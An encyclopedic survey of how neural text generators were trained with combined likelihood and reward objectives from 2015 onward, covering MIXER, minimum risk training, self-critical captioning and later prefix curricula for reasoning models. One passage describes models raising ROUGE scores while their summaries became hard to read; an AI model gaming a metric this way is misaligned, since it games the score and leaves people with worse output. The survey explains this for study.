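# Mixed maximum-likelihood and reinforcement objectives in neural text generation, 2015 to 2017

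## Neural text generators and their two training signals

In neural text generation, a neural network writes text such as a translation, a news headline, a photo caption or a turn in a conversation. By 2015, researchers usually trained such a network by adjusting it to give a high probability to text that people had written. Over the next two years, several research groups added a second signal, a numerical reward for the finished output, such as an automatic score of translation quality or the points an agent won in a negotiation. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. Training on the reward alone often failed, either because the network never started to improve or because the score rose while the text got worse, so the groups combined it with the older method. A procedure that uses both is called a *mixed objective*.

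### How an encoder-decoder writes

Most of these systems were recurrent encoder-decoders. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. An encoder-decoder uses two such networks, one to read the input and one to write the output. The name comes from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which used the network to score phrase pairs for an older kind of translation system. A few months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used an encoder-decoder to produce whole translations from English into French in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014).

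The encoder read the English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. The decoder started from those numbers and computed a score for each of the 80,000 French words in its vocabulary. The softmax function turned the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then chose a word and fed it back into the decoder, which updated its state and scored the vocabulary again for the next position. The program stopped when it chose an end-of-sentence marker.

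Greedy search takes the most likely word at each step. It can miss the most likely sentence, because the second most likely word may lead to a much better continuation. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and extends all of them, which takes longer the more it keeps. Sutskever and colleagues kept up to twelve. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. Reward training depends on sampling, for mathematical reasons explained below.

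### Maximum-likelihood training

Write $x$ for the input and $w_1,\dots,w_T$ for the words of the *reference*, the human-written output that goes with it. The probability of the whole reference is a product of one-word probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and maximum-likelihood training minimizes the negative of that sum:

$$L_{\text{ML}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x)$$

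Maximum-likelihood training is also called cross-entropy training. If the model gives the reference word a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss depends only on the reference word's probability, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to near-synonyms and other sensible alternatives or to nonsense.

The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the scores, has a simple form. Let $o_t$ be the list of scores at position $t$ and $p_t$ the probabilities that the softmax makes from them. The log-probability of the reference word is its own score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Differentiating gives

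$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ML}}}{\partial o_t}=p_t-\mathbf{1}(w_t)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(w_t)$ is a list with a 1 at the reference word and 0 everywhere else. Training subtracts a small multiple of this from the scores (strictly, it changes the network's parameters so as to move the scores that way). The reference word goes up and everything else goes down, each in proportion to the probability it had.

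In *teacher forcing*, the decoder receives the correct previous words as input during training, regardless of which words it would have chosen. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, credit the method to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. They explain that it is called teacher forcing because the true words, fed back in at every step, force the network to stay close to the true sequence. The method is efficient because a ten-word reference supplies ten separate corrections, each with a known right answer.

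Researchers usually report the results of such training as *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which the model's prediction is still split at each position, so a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that a good language model on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, while a randomly initialized one would have a perplexity near the vocabulary size, about 10,000.

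### The complaints of 2015

Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook had two objections to this recipe. One was that the decoder continues only correct prefixes in training, but has to continue its own output in use. Suppose a headline generator has produced "police arrest arrest". Human headlines don't begin that way, so training never corrected the model's behaviour after such a prefix, and the next word may be even worse. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch *exposure bias*. Some months earlier, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) had described the same mechanism in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. An early mistake puts the network in a state unlike those it encountered in training, which leads to more mistakes.

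Their remedy, scheduled sampling, kept the likelihood loss but changed the decoder's inputs. Before each word, a random draw decided whether the decoder received the true previous word or its own prediction, and predictions became more likely as training went on. On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, from 28.8 to 30.6.

It is hard to say how much of that gain came from curing exposure bias. When the team fed in words drawn uniformly at random instead of the model's own guesses, the score still rose, to 29.2. On a parsing task, they could not tell whether the method was fixing the mismatch or just reducing overfitting. Scheduled sampling also has a side effect, which Ranzato and colleagues illustrate with the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the method still uses the fifth reference word as the next target, which trains the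 model to write "walk" twice. Huszár, in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015), regarded the method as a treatment for symptoms, and Lamb and colleagues report his conclusion that it may not converge on the correct model even with unlimited data.

Lamb and colleagues have more direct evidence of the mismatch. They plotted the internal states of a network that synthesized vocal sounds, and after 500 steps the states under teacher forcing were clearly separated from those during free generation. However, 500 steps of raw audio are very different from a ten-word headline, and their remedy, which trained the network to make the two kinds of state indistinguishable, made no difference on word-level text. Sutskever and colleagues had also been surprised to find that their translator did well on long sentences, where compounding errors should do the most harm. Exposure bias was therefore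 a plausible diagnosis, but nobody had established how large the problem was in ordinary text. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) still listed it as one of the field's standard problems.

The other complaint was that researchers trained systems on the log-probabilities of single words but compared them by automatic scores of whole outputs. BLEU, the usual score in translation, measures precision, the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of that share for sequences of one to four words and multiplies the result by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score in summarization, has several versions. Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2, which measures recall, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in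 the output.

If the reference is "police arrest three men after the robbery" and the output is "police arrest three men", every word sequence in the output occurs in the reference, so all four BLEU precisions are 1. The output has four words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty lowers BLEU to $e^{1-7/4}\approx 0.47$. The output recovers three of the reference's six pairs of neighbouring words, so ROUGE-2 is 0.5. The output "three men arrest police after the robbery" reverses the meaning but also recovers three pairs, so it gets the same ROUGE-2 score. "Officers detained a trio following the heist" is a fair paraphrase but gets zero on both metrics. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100 and compute BLEU over a whole test set.

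Crude scores such as BLEU often improve when likelihood does, but not always. Sutskever and colleagues found that reversing the word order of the source sentence cut perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7 and raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. But when Bengio and colleagues added dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, to their captioning model, log-likelihood improved while BLEU-4 fell from 28.8 to 28.1.

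Although BLEU is used to judge which system is better, gradient-based training can't optimize it directly because the score doesn't change smoothly with the network's parameters. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* explains that a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. When a change is large enough to replace one word with another, the score jumps.

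### Reward training and its gradient

Reinforcement learning gets around the missing gradient by sampling outputs and scoring them. In its vocabulary the model is a *policy*, a decision-maker that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Each word is an action, and the reward $r$ arrives once, when the sentence is complete. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, which averages over every output $y$ that the model could produce:

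$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probability, so the reward itself never needs differentiating. Since the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This sum over all sentences has too many terms to compute, but the right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can estimate it from samples. The program draws one sentence from the model, scores it, and raises the sentence's log-probability in proportion to the score.

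This is REINFORCE, from Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, and that with one constant learning rate it points exactly along the gradient. He also gave a version for episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, as text generation requires.

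On its own, this rule is very noisy. BLEU is never negative, so the rule pushes up the probability of every sample with a positive score, and good samples only get a larger push than bad ones. Subtracting a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, reduces the noise by pushing better-than-expected samples up and worse-than-expected ones down. This doesn't bias the result as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the word just sampled. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla\log p$ over the model's samples is zero, and so is $b$ times that average. Williams' analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline over another. For their baseline, Ranzato and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the reward from the decoder's state.

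Now compare this with likelihood training. The log-probability of a sampled sentence is again a sum over positions, so the derivative from the likelihood case carries over, with the sampled word $\hat{w}_t$ standing where the reference word stood. Written as the gradient of a loss, the negative expected reward, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RL}}}{\partial o_t}=(r-b)\,\big(p_t-\mathbf{1}(\hat{w}_t)\big)$$

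The second bracket is the likelihood gradient, computed as though the model's own sample were the reference. The first bracket scales it.

For example, a program might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a vocabulary of three words and sample word two. The finished sentence receives a reward of 0.4, and the baseline is 0.3. Likelihood training with word two as the target would give the gradient (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). The reward gradient is this gradient multiplied by the reward minus the baseline, 0.1, which gives (0.05, −0.07, 0.02). Training subtracts the gradient, so both updates raise the probability of word two and lower the others, but the reward update is a tenth the size. If the reward were 0.2, the multiplier would be −0.1 and the probability of word two would fall. Without a baseline, the original reward of 0.4 would give (0.20, −0.28, 0.08), three quarters of which is noise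 that cancels only over many samples.

Likelihood training applies this formula to human text with the multiplier fixed at 1, while reward training applies it to the model's own text with a multiplier set by the score. In principle, reward training addresses both complaints raised in 2015, because the model trains on its own prefixes and the reward can be BLEU, ROUGE or any other score a program can compute, even if it isn't differentiable.

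Reward training gives the model less detailed feedback. A twenty-word sample gets one score, and that score drives the update at all twenty positions, including words that had nothing to do with the result. Shi and colleagues name high-variance gradient estimates and unstable training as the method's weaknesses. The reward also can add little to what the human text already supplies. RBC Borealis points out that a human translation scored against itself always gets a BLEU of 1, so rewarding the model for human translations amounts to ordinary likelihood training.

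### Two ways for reward training to fail

The reward alone gives a randomly initialized model almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every sample scores zero. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and ten positions to fill, there are $10{,}000^{10}=10^{40}$ possible sequences, and the model samples them almost uniformly. If the reward is ROUGE-2, the score depends on matching pairs of neighbouring words. A ten-word reference and a random ten-word output each contain nine such pairs, and any given pair in the output has one chance in $10^8$ of matching any given pair in the reference. The chance of even one match is about one in 1.2 million. A nonzero BLEU score is even less likely, because it requires a matching four-word sequence, and the chance of that is about one in 200 trillion. When sample after sample gets a reward of zero, a sensible baseline settles at zero too, so $r-b$ vanishes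 and the model is not updated.

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random start on summarization, translation or captioning, so they published no scores for it. Bengio and colleagues trained a captioning model on its own guesses from the first step. It reached a BLEU-4 of only 11.2, against 28.8 for ordinary teacher forcing, even though it received the correct target at every word, a far richer signal than one reward per sentence. On the parsing task, the same training method often produced output that was not a valid parse tree.

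A *warm start* means that reward training begins from a model already trained by maximum likelihood. At a perplexity of 50, ten positions leave the equivalent of $50^{10}$ choices, or about $10^{17}$. That number is still enormous, but most of the sentences the model samples after a warm start share some words with the reference. Some share more than others, so they receive different rewards.

The warm start does not guarantee that a higher score means a better sentence. REINFORCE raises the probability of any output that beats the baseline, whatever the reason, and the headline about three men arresting the police shows that ROUGE-2 may have little to do with meaning. A model can therefore train smoothly and improve on its metric while its output gets worse, as happened with summarizers whose ROUGE scores rose while their summaries became hard to read.

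These are separate failures, although both can occur in *reward-only training*, in which the reward supplies every update, with or without a warm start. A flat reward curve shows that training never took off, but the curve looks excellent when a model earns its score with bad text, so somebody has to read the output to find out. The likelihood part also has a different role in each case. A model that cannot get started may need it only at the beginning. A model that scores well with bad text has already had that beginning, so something else has to preserve the quality of its language while it trains on the reward.

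Researchers combined the two signals in different ways. Ranzato and colleagues phased out likelihood training with an algorithm called MIXER. Others used it only to initialize the model, or kept it until the end of training as a weighted term in the loss. Researchers working on open-domain chat included likelihood in the reward, as a score for how well a reply fitted the conversation. Some dialogue researchers alternated supervised updates with reward updates. Another line of work replaced the mixture with a single objective that builds the reward into likelihood training.

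## Withdrawing likelihood step by step: the MIXER curriculum

Ranzato and colleagues proposed withdrawing likelihood training gradually as training on the reward replaces it. Their algorithm, Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER), starts from a model that already imitates the references, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts from a random policy. MIXER then lets the model depart from the references a little at a time, until it writes nearly the whole output itself and learns from the score.

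### The moving boundary

MIXER begins with ordinary likelihood training for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training data. After that, a boundary at position $s$ divides every sequence. Up to the boundary, the decoder receives the reference words and trains on them by likelihood. Past it, the decoder samples its own words and REINFORCE trains it on the score. The gradient on the decoder's scores at position $t$ therefore combines the two formulas from the previous section:

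$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t}=\begin{cases}p_t-\mathbf{1}(w_t) & \text{if } t\le s\\[4pt](r-b_t)\,\big(p_t-\mathbf{1}(\hat{w}_t)\big) & \text{if } t>s\end{cases}$$

In a sequence of $T$ positions, $s$ starts at $T-\Delta$, so the reward trains only the last $\Delta$ words. After a few epochs $s$ drops to $T-2\Delta$, then to $T-3\Delta$, and so on toward the beginning.

Suppose the reference is "police arrest three men after the robbery" and $\Delta$ is 2. In the first mixed stage, the decoder receives "police arrest three men after", with a likelihood loss on each of those five words, and samples the last two, perhaps "the theft". In the next stage, it receives only "police arrest three" and samples the remaining four words.

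A short ending is much easier to explore than a whole sentence. At a perplexity of 50, two free positions leave the equivalent of 2,500 continuations, so the model samples both good and bad endings often enough for the reward to distinguish them. Fifteen leave about $3\times10^{25}$. By the time the boundary reaches the early words, the model has already been trained to finish the sentence.

The baseline $b_t$ comes from the linear regression on the decoder's state, so it varies by position. The regression is trained to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. Ranzato and colleagues did not backpropagate the regression's errors into the recurrent network, to prevent feedback loops. They still wanted to improve the baseline, because poor estimates slow both REINFORCE and MIXER. They also smoothed BLEU with a constant of 0.1 so that a sample without a matching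 four-word sequence would not automatically score zero.

They searched over settings to choose a schedule for each task. For summarization, they ran the decoder for 15 steps, trained by likelihood alone for 20 epochs, and then moved the boundary back two positions ($\Delta = 2$) every five epochs. The prefix trained by likelihood shrinks from 13 words to 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and finally 1 over seven mixed stages, and training takes 55 epochs in all. Captioning used the same schedule. For translation, they used 25 steps, 25 likelihood epochs and $\Delta = 3$, so the prefix shrinks from 22 words to 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 4 and finally 1, and training takes 65 epochs.

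Headlines averaged about ten words, so if the boundary sits at a fixed step, the reward has little effect on a typical headline until the third mixed stage, when the prefix falls to nine words.

### Results on headlines, translations and captions

For summarization, the model read the first sentence of a news article and wrote its headline. Ranzato and colleagues trained it on about 179,000 such pairs from the Gigaword news collection. The decoder was a plain recurrent network with 128 hidden units. For translation, they used about 153,000 sentences of German and English subtitles from TED talks and a 256-unit LSTM decoder, a recurrent network that holds information over longer spans. For captioning, they trained a 512-unit LSTM on about 80,000 photographs, each with five human captions. These networks were small even then, and far smaller than the translator of Sutskever and colleagues.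 The reward was ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two tasks.

They compared MIXER with plain likelihood training and with two methods that expose a model to its own predictions but do not compute a reward. One was scheduled sampling, which they called Data as Demonstrator (DAD) after an earlier algorithm by Venkatraman and colleagues.

The other, end-to-end backpropagation, was their own invention. At each step the program keeps the $k$ most probable words, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and feeds the decoder a weighted blend of those words as its next input. Unlike a single chosen word, the blend changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can also send corrections back through the inputs. The loss is still cross-entropy against the reference. The schedule is much like MIXER's. The decoder first gets only reference words, then its own blends for the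 last $\Delta$ steps, then for the last $2\Delta$.

With greedy search, the test scores were as follows.

| Task and metric | Likelihood | DAD | End-to-end backpropagation | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on every task, but the source of its gain seems to differ by task. On translation, DAD gained 2.38 points without any reward, compared with MIXER's 2.99, so most of MIXER's improvement may come from training on the model's own words. On summarization, DAD lowered the score while MIXER raised it by 3.21, which suggests that the reward was responsible. End-to-end backpropagation is the closest control for the schedule because it withdraws the reference words in the same order, and it produced no meaningful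 gain on any task. It isn't a clean control, though, because it feeds the decoder blends of several words, which the decoder never receives in use.

### Beam search and better baselines

MIXER compares best with the baselines under greedy search, although beam search improved every method. Ranzato and colleagues report that greedy MIXER beat baselines that used beam search on two of the three tasks, and that it ran several times faster because it follows only one candidate.

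Translation was the exception. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, report that with a beam of ten, the same translation models score 20.28 for likelihood, 22.40 for DAD and 21.83 for MIXER. DAD overtakes MIXER, and MIXER's lead over plain likelihood shrinks from 2.99 points with greedy decoding to 1.55. Someone who could run a beam search in 2015 therefore had less reason to train on rewards than someone decoding greedily.

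The likelihood baseline was also weak. Wiseman and Rush trained their own likelihood model on the same data, with a decoder of the same size but an LSTM encoder and a somewhat different attention mechanism (the component that lets the decoder look back at particular source words). It scored 22.53 with greedy search, well above MIXER's 20.73. A year later, *Towards Neural Phrase-based Machine Translation* (2017) reported 26.17 for a well-tuned likelihood model on this test set, and 27.61 with beam search. MIXER had improved a model that had a lot of room left, and better ordinary engineering raised the score more. A reward might still improve a strong model, so these results don't refute MIXER.

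### One metric against another

For summarization, Ranzato and colleagues also trained a MIXER model on BLEU instead of ROUGE-2 and evaluated each model on both metrics.

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with BLEU as reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 as reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |

They took these figures as evidence that a model should train on the metric that will judge it. But the table also shows that training on one metric can worsen another. The model trained on BLEU improved on both metrics, so about two thirds of the ROUGE-2 gain doesn't depend on training for ROUGE-2. The model trained on ROUGE-2 produced the best headlines of the three sets by ROUGE-2 but the worst by BLEU, 2.36 points below plain likelihood. One possible explanation is length, since extra words don't reduce ROUGE-2 recall but do lower BLEU's precision. They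 published no output lengths, so this is a guess.

Ranzato and colleagues collected no human ratings of readability or accuracy, which could have settled which set was better. They did print some sample headlines. In one, MIXER wrote "china official dismisses reports" and named the mobile licences in question, while the likelihood model's headline ended with "mobile phone phone". In another, the source sentence was a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, and MIXER began its headline "greece does not take radical measures", which turns a condition into a fact. The outputs were also short, at most 15 words for headlines and captions and 25 for translations. Such short text has little room to repeat itself or become incoherent, so these experiments could not show whether the curriculum prevents these problems in longer text.

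### The two negative results

Plain REINFORCE never converged from a random start. Ranzato and colleagues also tried a hybrid loss that combined likelihood and REINFORCE, but without the incremental schedule, and found it "insufficient to make training take off from random chance".

Both failures therefore concern models that start from random parameters. They are good evidence that a model needs likelihood training before it can learn anything from the reward. Wiseman and Rush had the same problem with a different method, which penalizes a model whenever the reference falls out of its beam. Their model failed to learn from a random start, possibly because a sequence-level signal is so sparse, and they had to pretrain it with cross-entropy.

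There is much less evidence for withdrawing likelihood *gradually*. Ranzato and colleagues don't report the obvious test, which is to train a model by likelihood for 20 epochs and then switch the whole sequence to REINFORCE at once. If that model matched MIXER, the moving boundary would be unnecessary. Some later researchers complained that MIXER was sensitive to its schedule, while others applied the curriculum to chat replies and to whole rounds of a dialogue.

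### Prefix curricula for reasoning models

The idea returned in the 2020s, when researchers trained large language models to solve mathematical and logical problems. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, so if every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from it, much as a random headline generator learns nothing from ROUGE-2. The remedy is to give the model the first part of a worked solution (a demonstration) and let it finish.

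Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start the model near the end of a demonstration and gradually move the starting point back to the beginning. They trace the idea to earlier work on reinforcement learning from demonstrations. A model that can already finish from step six has only one new step to find when it starts from step five, so the search should grow linearly with the solution's length instead of exponentially. Unlike MIXER, their method uses the prefix only as context and doesn't train on it. A KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the initial model's output probabilities, limits how far the reward can change the model.

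Xi and colleagues also ran something close to the comparison missing from the MIXER experiments. All their models had a warm start from likelihood training. One group then trained on the reward from the beginning of the solution, while another moved through five or six stages with progressively shorter prefixes. The staged models did only slightly better, and their accuracy fell sharply at each change of stage. Mixing all the prefix lengths throughout training worked better, beating ordinary reward training by an average of 4.1 points over eight tasks. The setting is very different from headline generation, but the results suggest that moving a hard boundary on a schedule, as MIXER does, adds little once a model has a warm start.

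The closest modern counterpart to MIXER's loss is in *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025), which trains the prefix by likelihood and the continuation by reward, and shortens the prefix until it disappears. To avoid sudden jumps, *UFT* draws the number of revealed segments at random for each problem and lowers the average along a smooth curve. The model gets no prefix after the first 300 of 500 training steps. The likelihood term has a weight of only 0.001.

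Liu and colleagues also proved a version of the argument about search. They treat the solution as a path through a tree with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps. For any algorithm that learns only from the reward, some problem requires it to explore at least $B^H/4$ complete paths before it has an even chance of answering correctly. With ten choices and ten steps, that is 2.5 billion paths. With prefixes, the number grows only polynomially in $H$. The lower bound applies to the worst case, in which nothing hints at the right path. A pretrained model has plenty of hints, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why random starts fail than for predicting the benefit for a capable model.

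Their experiments are consistent with that interpretation. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 3.25% accuracy with reward-only training, 7.28% with likelihood followed by reward, and 9.45% with the shrinking prefix. For a model six times larger, the figures were 32.15%, 17.34% and 30.93%. The larger model could find correct answers without likelihood training, and a full stage of it cut accuracy by almost half.

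Researchers disagree about what to do with the words of the prefix. Su, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compared options on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Reward training alone averaged 50.4 on five benchmarks, and adding prefixes as context raised the average to 52.7. When they also trained on the prefix words by ordinary likelihood, much as MIXER does, the average fell to 32.3.

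They blame improbable words. Likelihood training pushes hardest on words to which the model gives almost no probability, and in the process the model can put probability on text that neither it nor the demonstrator would write, such as repetitions. Their fix amounts to multiplying the likelihood gradient for each word by

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{p}{0.1}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for that word. A word with a probability of 0.1 or more gets the full update, and a word with a probability of 0.001 gets a hundredth of it. With this change the average rose to 56.6.

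Ordinary likelihood caused no such collapse in MIXER, probably because the model had already trained on the same references for at least 20 epochs, so it assigned few of their words a low probability. Su and colleagues' demonstrations came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and they had not trained their own model on them beforehand.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, likewise found that a plain likelihood loss on the demonstrations lowered the average, from 45.5 to 40.1. In their method, the reward determines how strongly the model learns the prefix. For each problem, the model makes several attempts from scratch and one from a prefix. Training raises the probability of both the prefix words and the continuation if the attempt with the prefix beats the group's average, and lowers it if the attempt does worse.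 Within the prefix, the method updates only the 20% of positions where the model is most uncertain. It averaged 51.8, against 48.2 for likelihood training followed by reward training. In the same comparison, Liu and colleagues' method reached only 44.2, slightly below reward-only training, so its advantage evidently depends on the model and the data.

This work also differs from MIXER in its reward. BLEU and ROUGE tie even the words that MIXER trains by reward to the human text, whereas an answer checker accepts any continuation that ends in the right result. *IRIS* (Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of reward for mathematics in English, Hindi and Marathi. After likelihood training, the model completes the last two steps of a solution, then the last three, and eventually all of them. The reward includes a bonus for similarity to the reference steps. This bonus is largest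 for the shortest continuations and falls to zero when the model writes the whole solution, so the dependence on the reference fades through the reward instead of the loss.

By 2026, several groups had replaced the fixed timetable with one that depends on the model's performance. Su and colleagues had already begun each problem with unaided attempts and revealed more of the solution only when the average reward was low. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the prefix for each problem after every epoch, revealing one more segment of the solution if every attempt failed and hiding one if any succeeded. The prefix can therefore grow as well as shrink, unlike MIXER's, which only shrinks.

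Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, worked out what a good length would be. In their method, the model continues from a prefix, and training falls back on the full demonstration if the continuation is wrong. They wanted the resulting solutions to resemble the correct ones that the model would write by itself. The distance between the two distributions, measured as a KL divergence, is

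$$\log\frac{p}{\pi(r)}-dS+(1-d)\log(1-d)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem unaided, and $\pi(r)$ is the probability it assigns to the whole demonstration. $S$ is the negative log-probability of the hidden part of the demonstration, and $d$ is the chance that the model completes the solution correctly in different words. The first term doesn't depend on the prefix, and the last is at most $1/e$ in absolute value, so a good prefix makes $dS$ large.

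For example, with no prefix, $S$ might be 100 and $d$ only 0.001, for a product of 0.1. With nearly everything revealed, $S$ might be 2 and $d$ 0.9, which gives 1.8. A prefix in the middle, with $S$ at 50 and $d$ at 0.3, gives 15, so the easiest prefix to complete is not the best one to learn from. MIXER starts with such easy endings, although it also trains its model on the reference words before the boundary. Because $d$ changes with every problem and every update, Wang and colleagues train a small selector to learn from the outcomes which prefix lengths work.

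*AutoScaffold* (2026) uses an AI teacher to read the training results and set the prefix for each problem. In one run on mathematics, the teacher raised the average share of the solution shown to the model from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps, then lowered it to 26.7% by the end of training.

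## Using likelihood only to initialize the model

In 2015 and 2016, three other groups switched abruptly from likelihood to reward during training, an approach Ranzato and colleagues had left untested. They thought that a model pretrained with likelihood needs no further likelihood loss as long as the reward signal is estimated well, and each group estimated it differently.

### Minimum risk training

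Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took a translator trained by likelihood and then minimized the expected loss of its output, which they call the risk. The loss $\Delta(y)$ was the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU, so a perfect match scores −1. For each source sentence they sampled up to 100 translations, removed duplicates, added the reference, and treated the resulting set $S$ as though it held every possible translation:

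$$\tilde R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\Delta(y),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The renormalized probabilities $Q$ add up to 1 over the set. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla\tilde R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(\Delta(y)-\tilde R\big)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$$

so the average loss of the set acts as the baseline, and there is no need to fit a regression. In an example from the paper, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for a risk of −0.50. The first candidate beats the average by 0.5, so training pushes it up. The second falls short by 0.2 and goes down, and the third gets no push of its own. Once the probabilities have moved to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk is −0.83.

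An exponent $\alpha$ of 0.005 worked best, and raising it to 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically. At 0.005, a translation that is 500 million times as probable as another under the model gets only about 1.1 times the weight, so the candidates count almost equally.

The set includes the reference translation, and no sample can score better than it does, so the updates keep raising its probability. This amounts to a likelihood gradient on human text, so the method still trains on the human translation even though it has no separate likelihood loss. This may also be why Shen and colleagues could say that training from a random start is possible, only much slower, although REINFORCE had never made progress from one, because the reference earns a reward even if every sample is worthless.

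On five Chinese–English test sets, BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points, with the largest gain from 33.73 to 40.93. The gains were much smaller for English–French (29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese data benefited from having four references per sentence, and that distant languages have more to gain. Longer likelihood training would not have produced the same improvement, since the Chinese–English model's BLEU peaked after about 20 hours and then fell. Shen and colleagues also had two people compare 100 pairs of translations blind. The evaluators preferred the reward-trained version about 54% of the time and the likelihood version about 23%, so at least for this language pair, the model with higher BLEU also produced better translations.

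### The greedy output as a baseline

For image captions, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a cheaper baseline. The model writes two captions for each image, one by sampling and one by greedy search, which is how it will write in use. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline. If $\hat w$ is the sampled caption and $\bar w$ the greedy one, the gradient on the decoder's scores is

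$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t}=\big(r(\hat w)-r(\bar w)\big)\,\big(p_t-\mathbf{1}(\hat w_t)\big)$$

The reward was CIDEr, a score that compares a caption's word sequences with those in several human captions and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset. Suppose the greedy caption "a dog in a field" scores 0.9 and the sample "a dog catching a frisbee" scores 1.4, so the multiplier is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. After "a dog", the model gave "in" a probability of 0.6, "catching" 0.3 and some third word 0.1. The gradient with respect to the logits is 0.5 × (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), or (0.30, −0.35, 0.05), and subtracting it raises the logit for "catching" and lowers the other two. A sample that scored 0.6 would have a multiplier of −0.3 and become less likely. If the sample matches the greedy caption, the multiplier is zero and nothing changes.

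With greedy decoding and CIDEr multiplied by 100, the likelihood model scored 90.9, MIXER 104.9 and self-critical training 106.3. Both reward-trained models used MIXER's curriculum, a moving boundary between likelihood and reward, so this comparison isn't evidence against the curriculum. Rennie and colleagues later concluded that captioning on this dataset, MSCOCO, did not require it. Training without it was faster and gave equal or better results, both with their own baseline and with a learned one like MIXER's.

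Rennie and colleagues then trained a stronger model, which can attend to parts of the image, on the reward for the whole sentence from the first step after the warm start. The abrupt switch worked: the best of the likelihood models they started from had scored 97.9, while self-critical training averaged 113.8, a learned baseline 113.2, and REINFORCE with no baseline 110.4. Most of the gain didn't require a baseline, which suggests that the warm start mattered more than careful estimation of the reward. But captions are short, and their claim about the curriculum covers only MSCOCO.

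### A value for every word

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, objected to MIXER's way of assigning credit, which gives every sampled word the whole sentence's score. Their alternative is to stop after each word, let the model finish the caption $K$ times, and average the scores of the finished captions:

$$Q_t\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r\big(\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_t,\;c^{(k)}\big)$$

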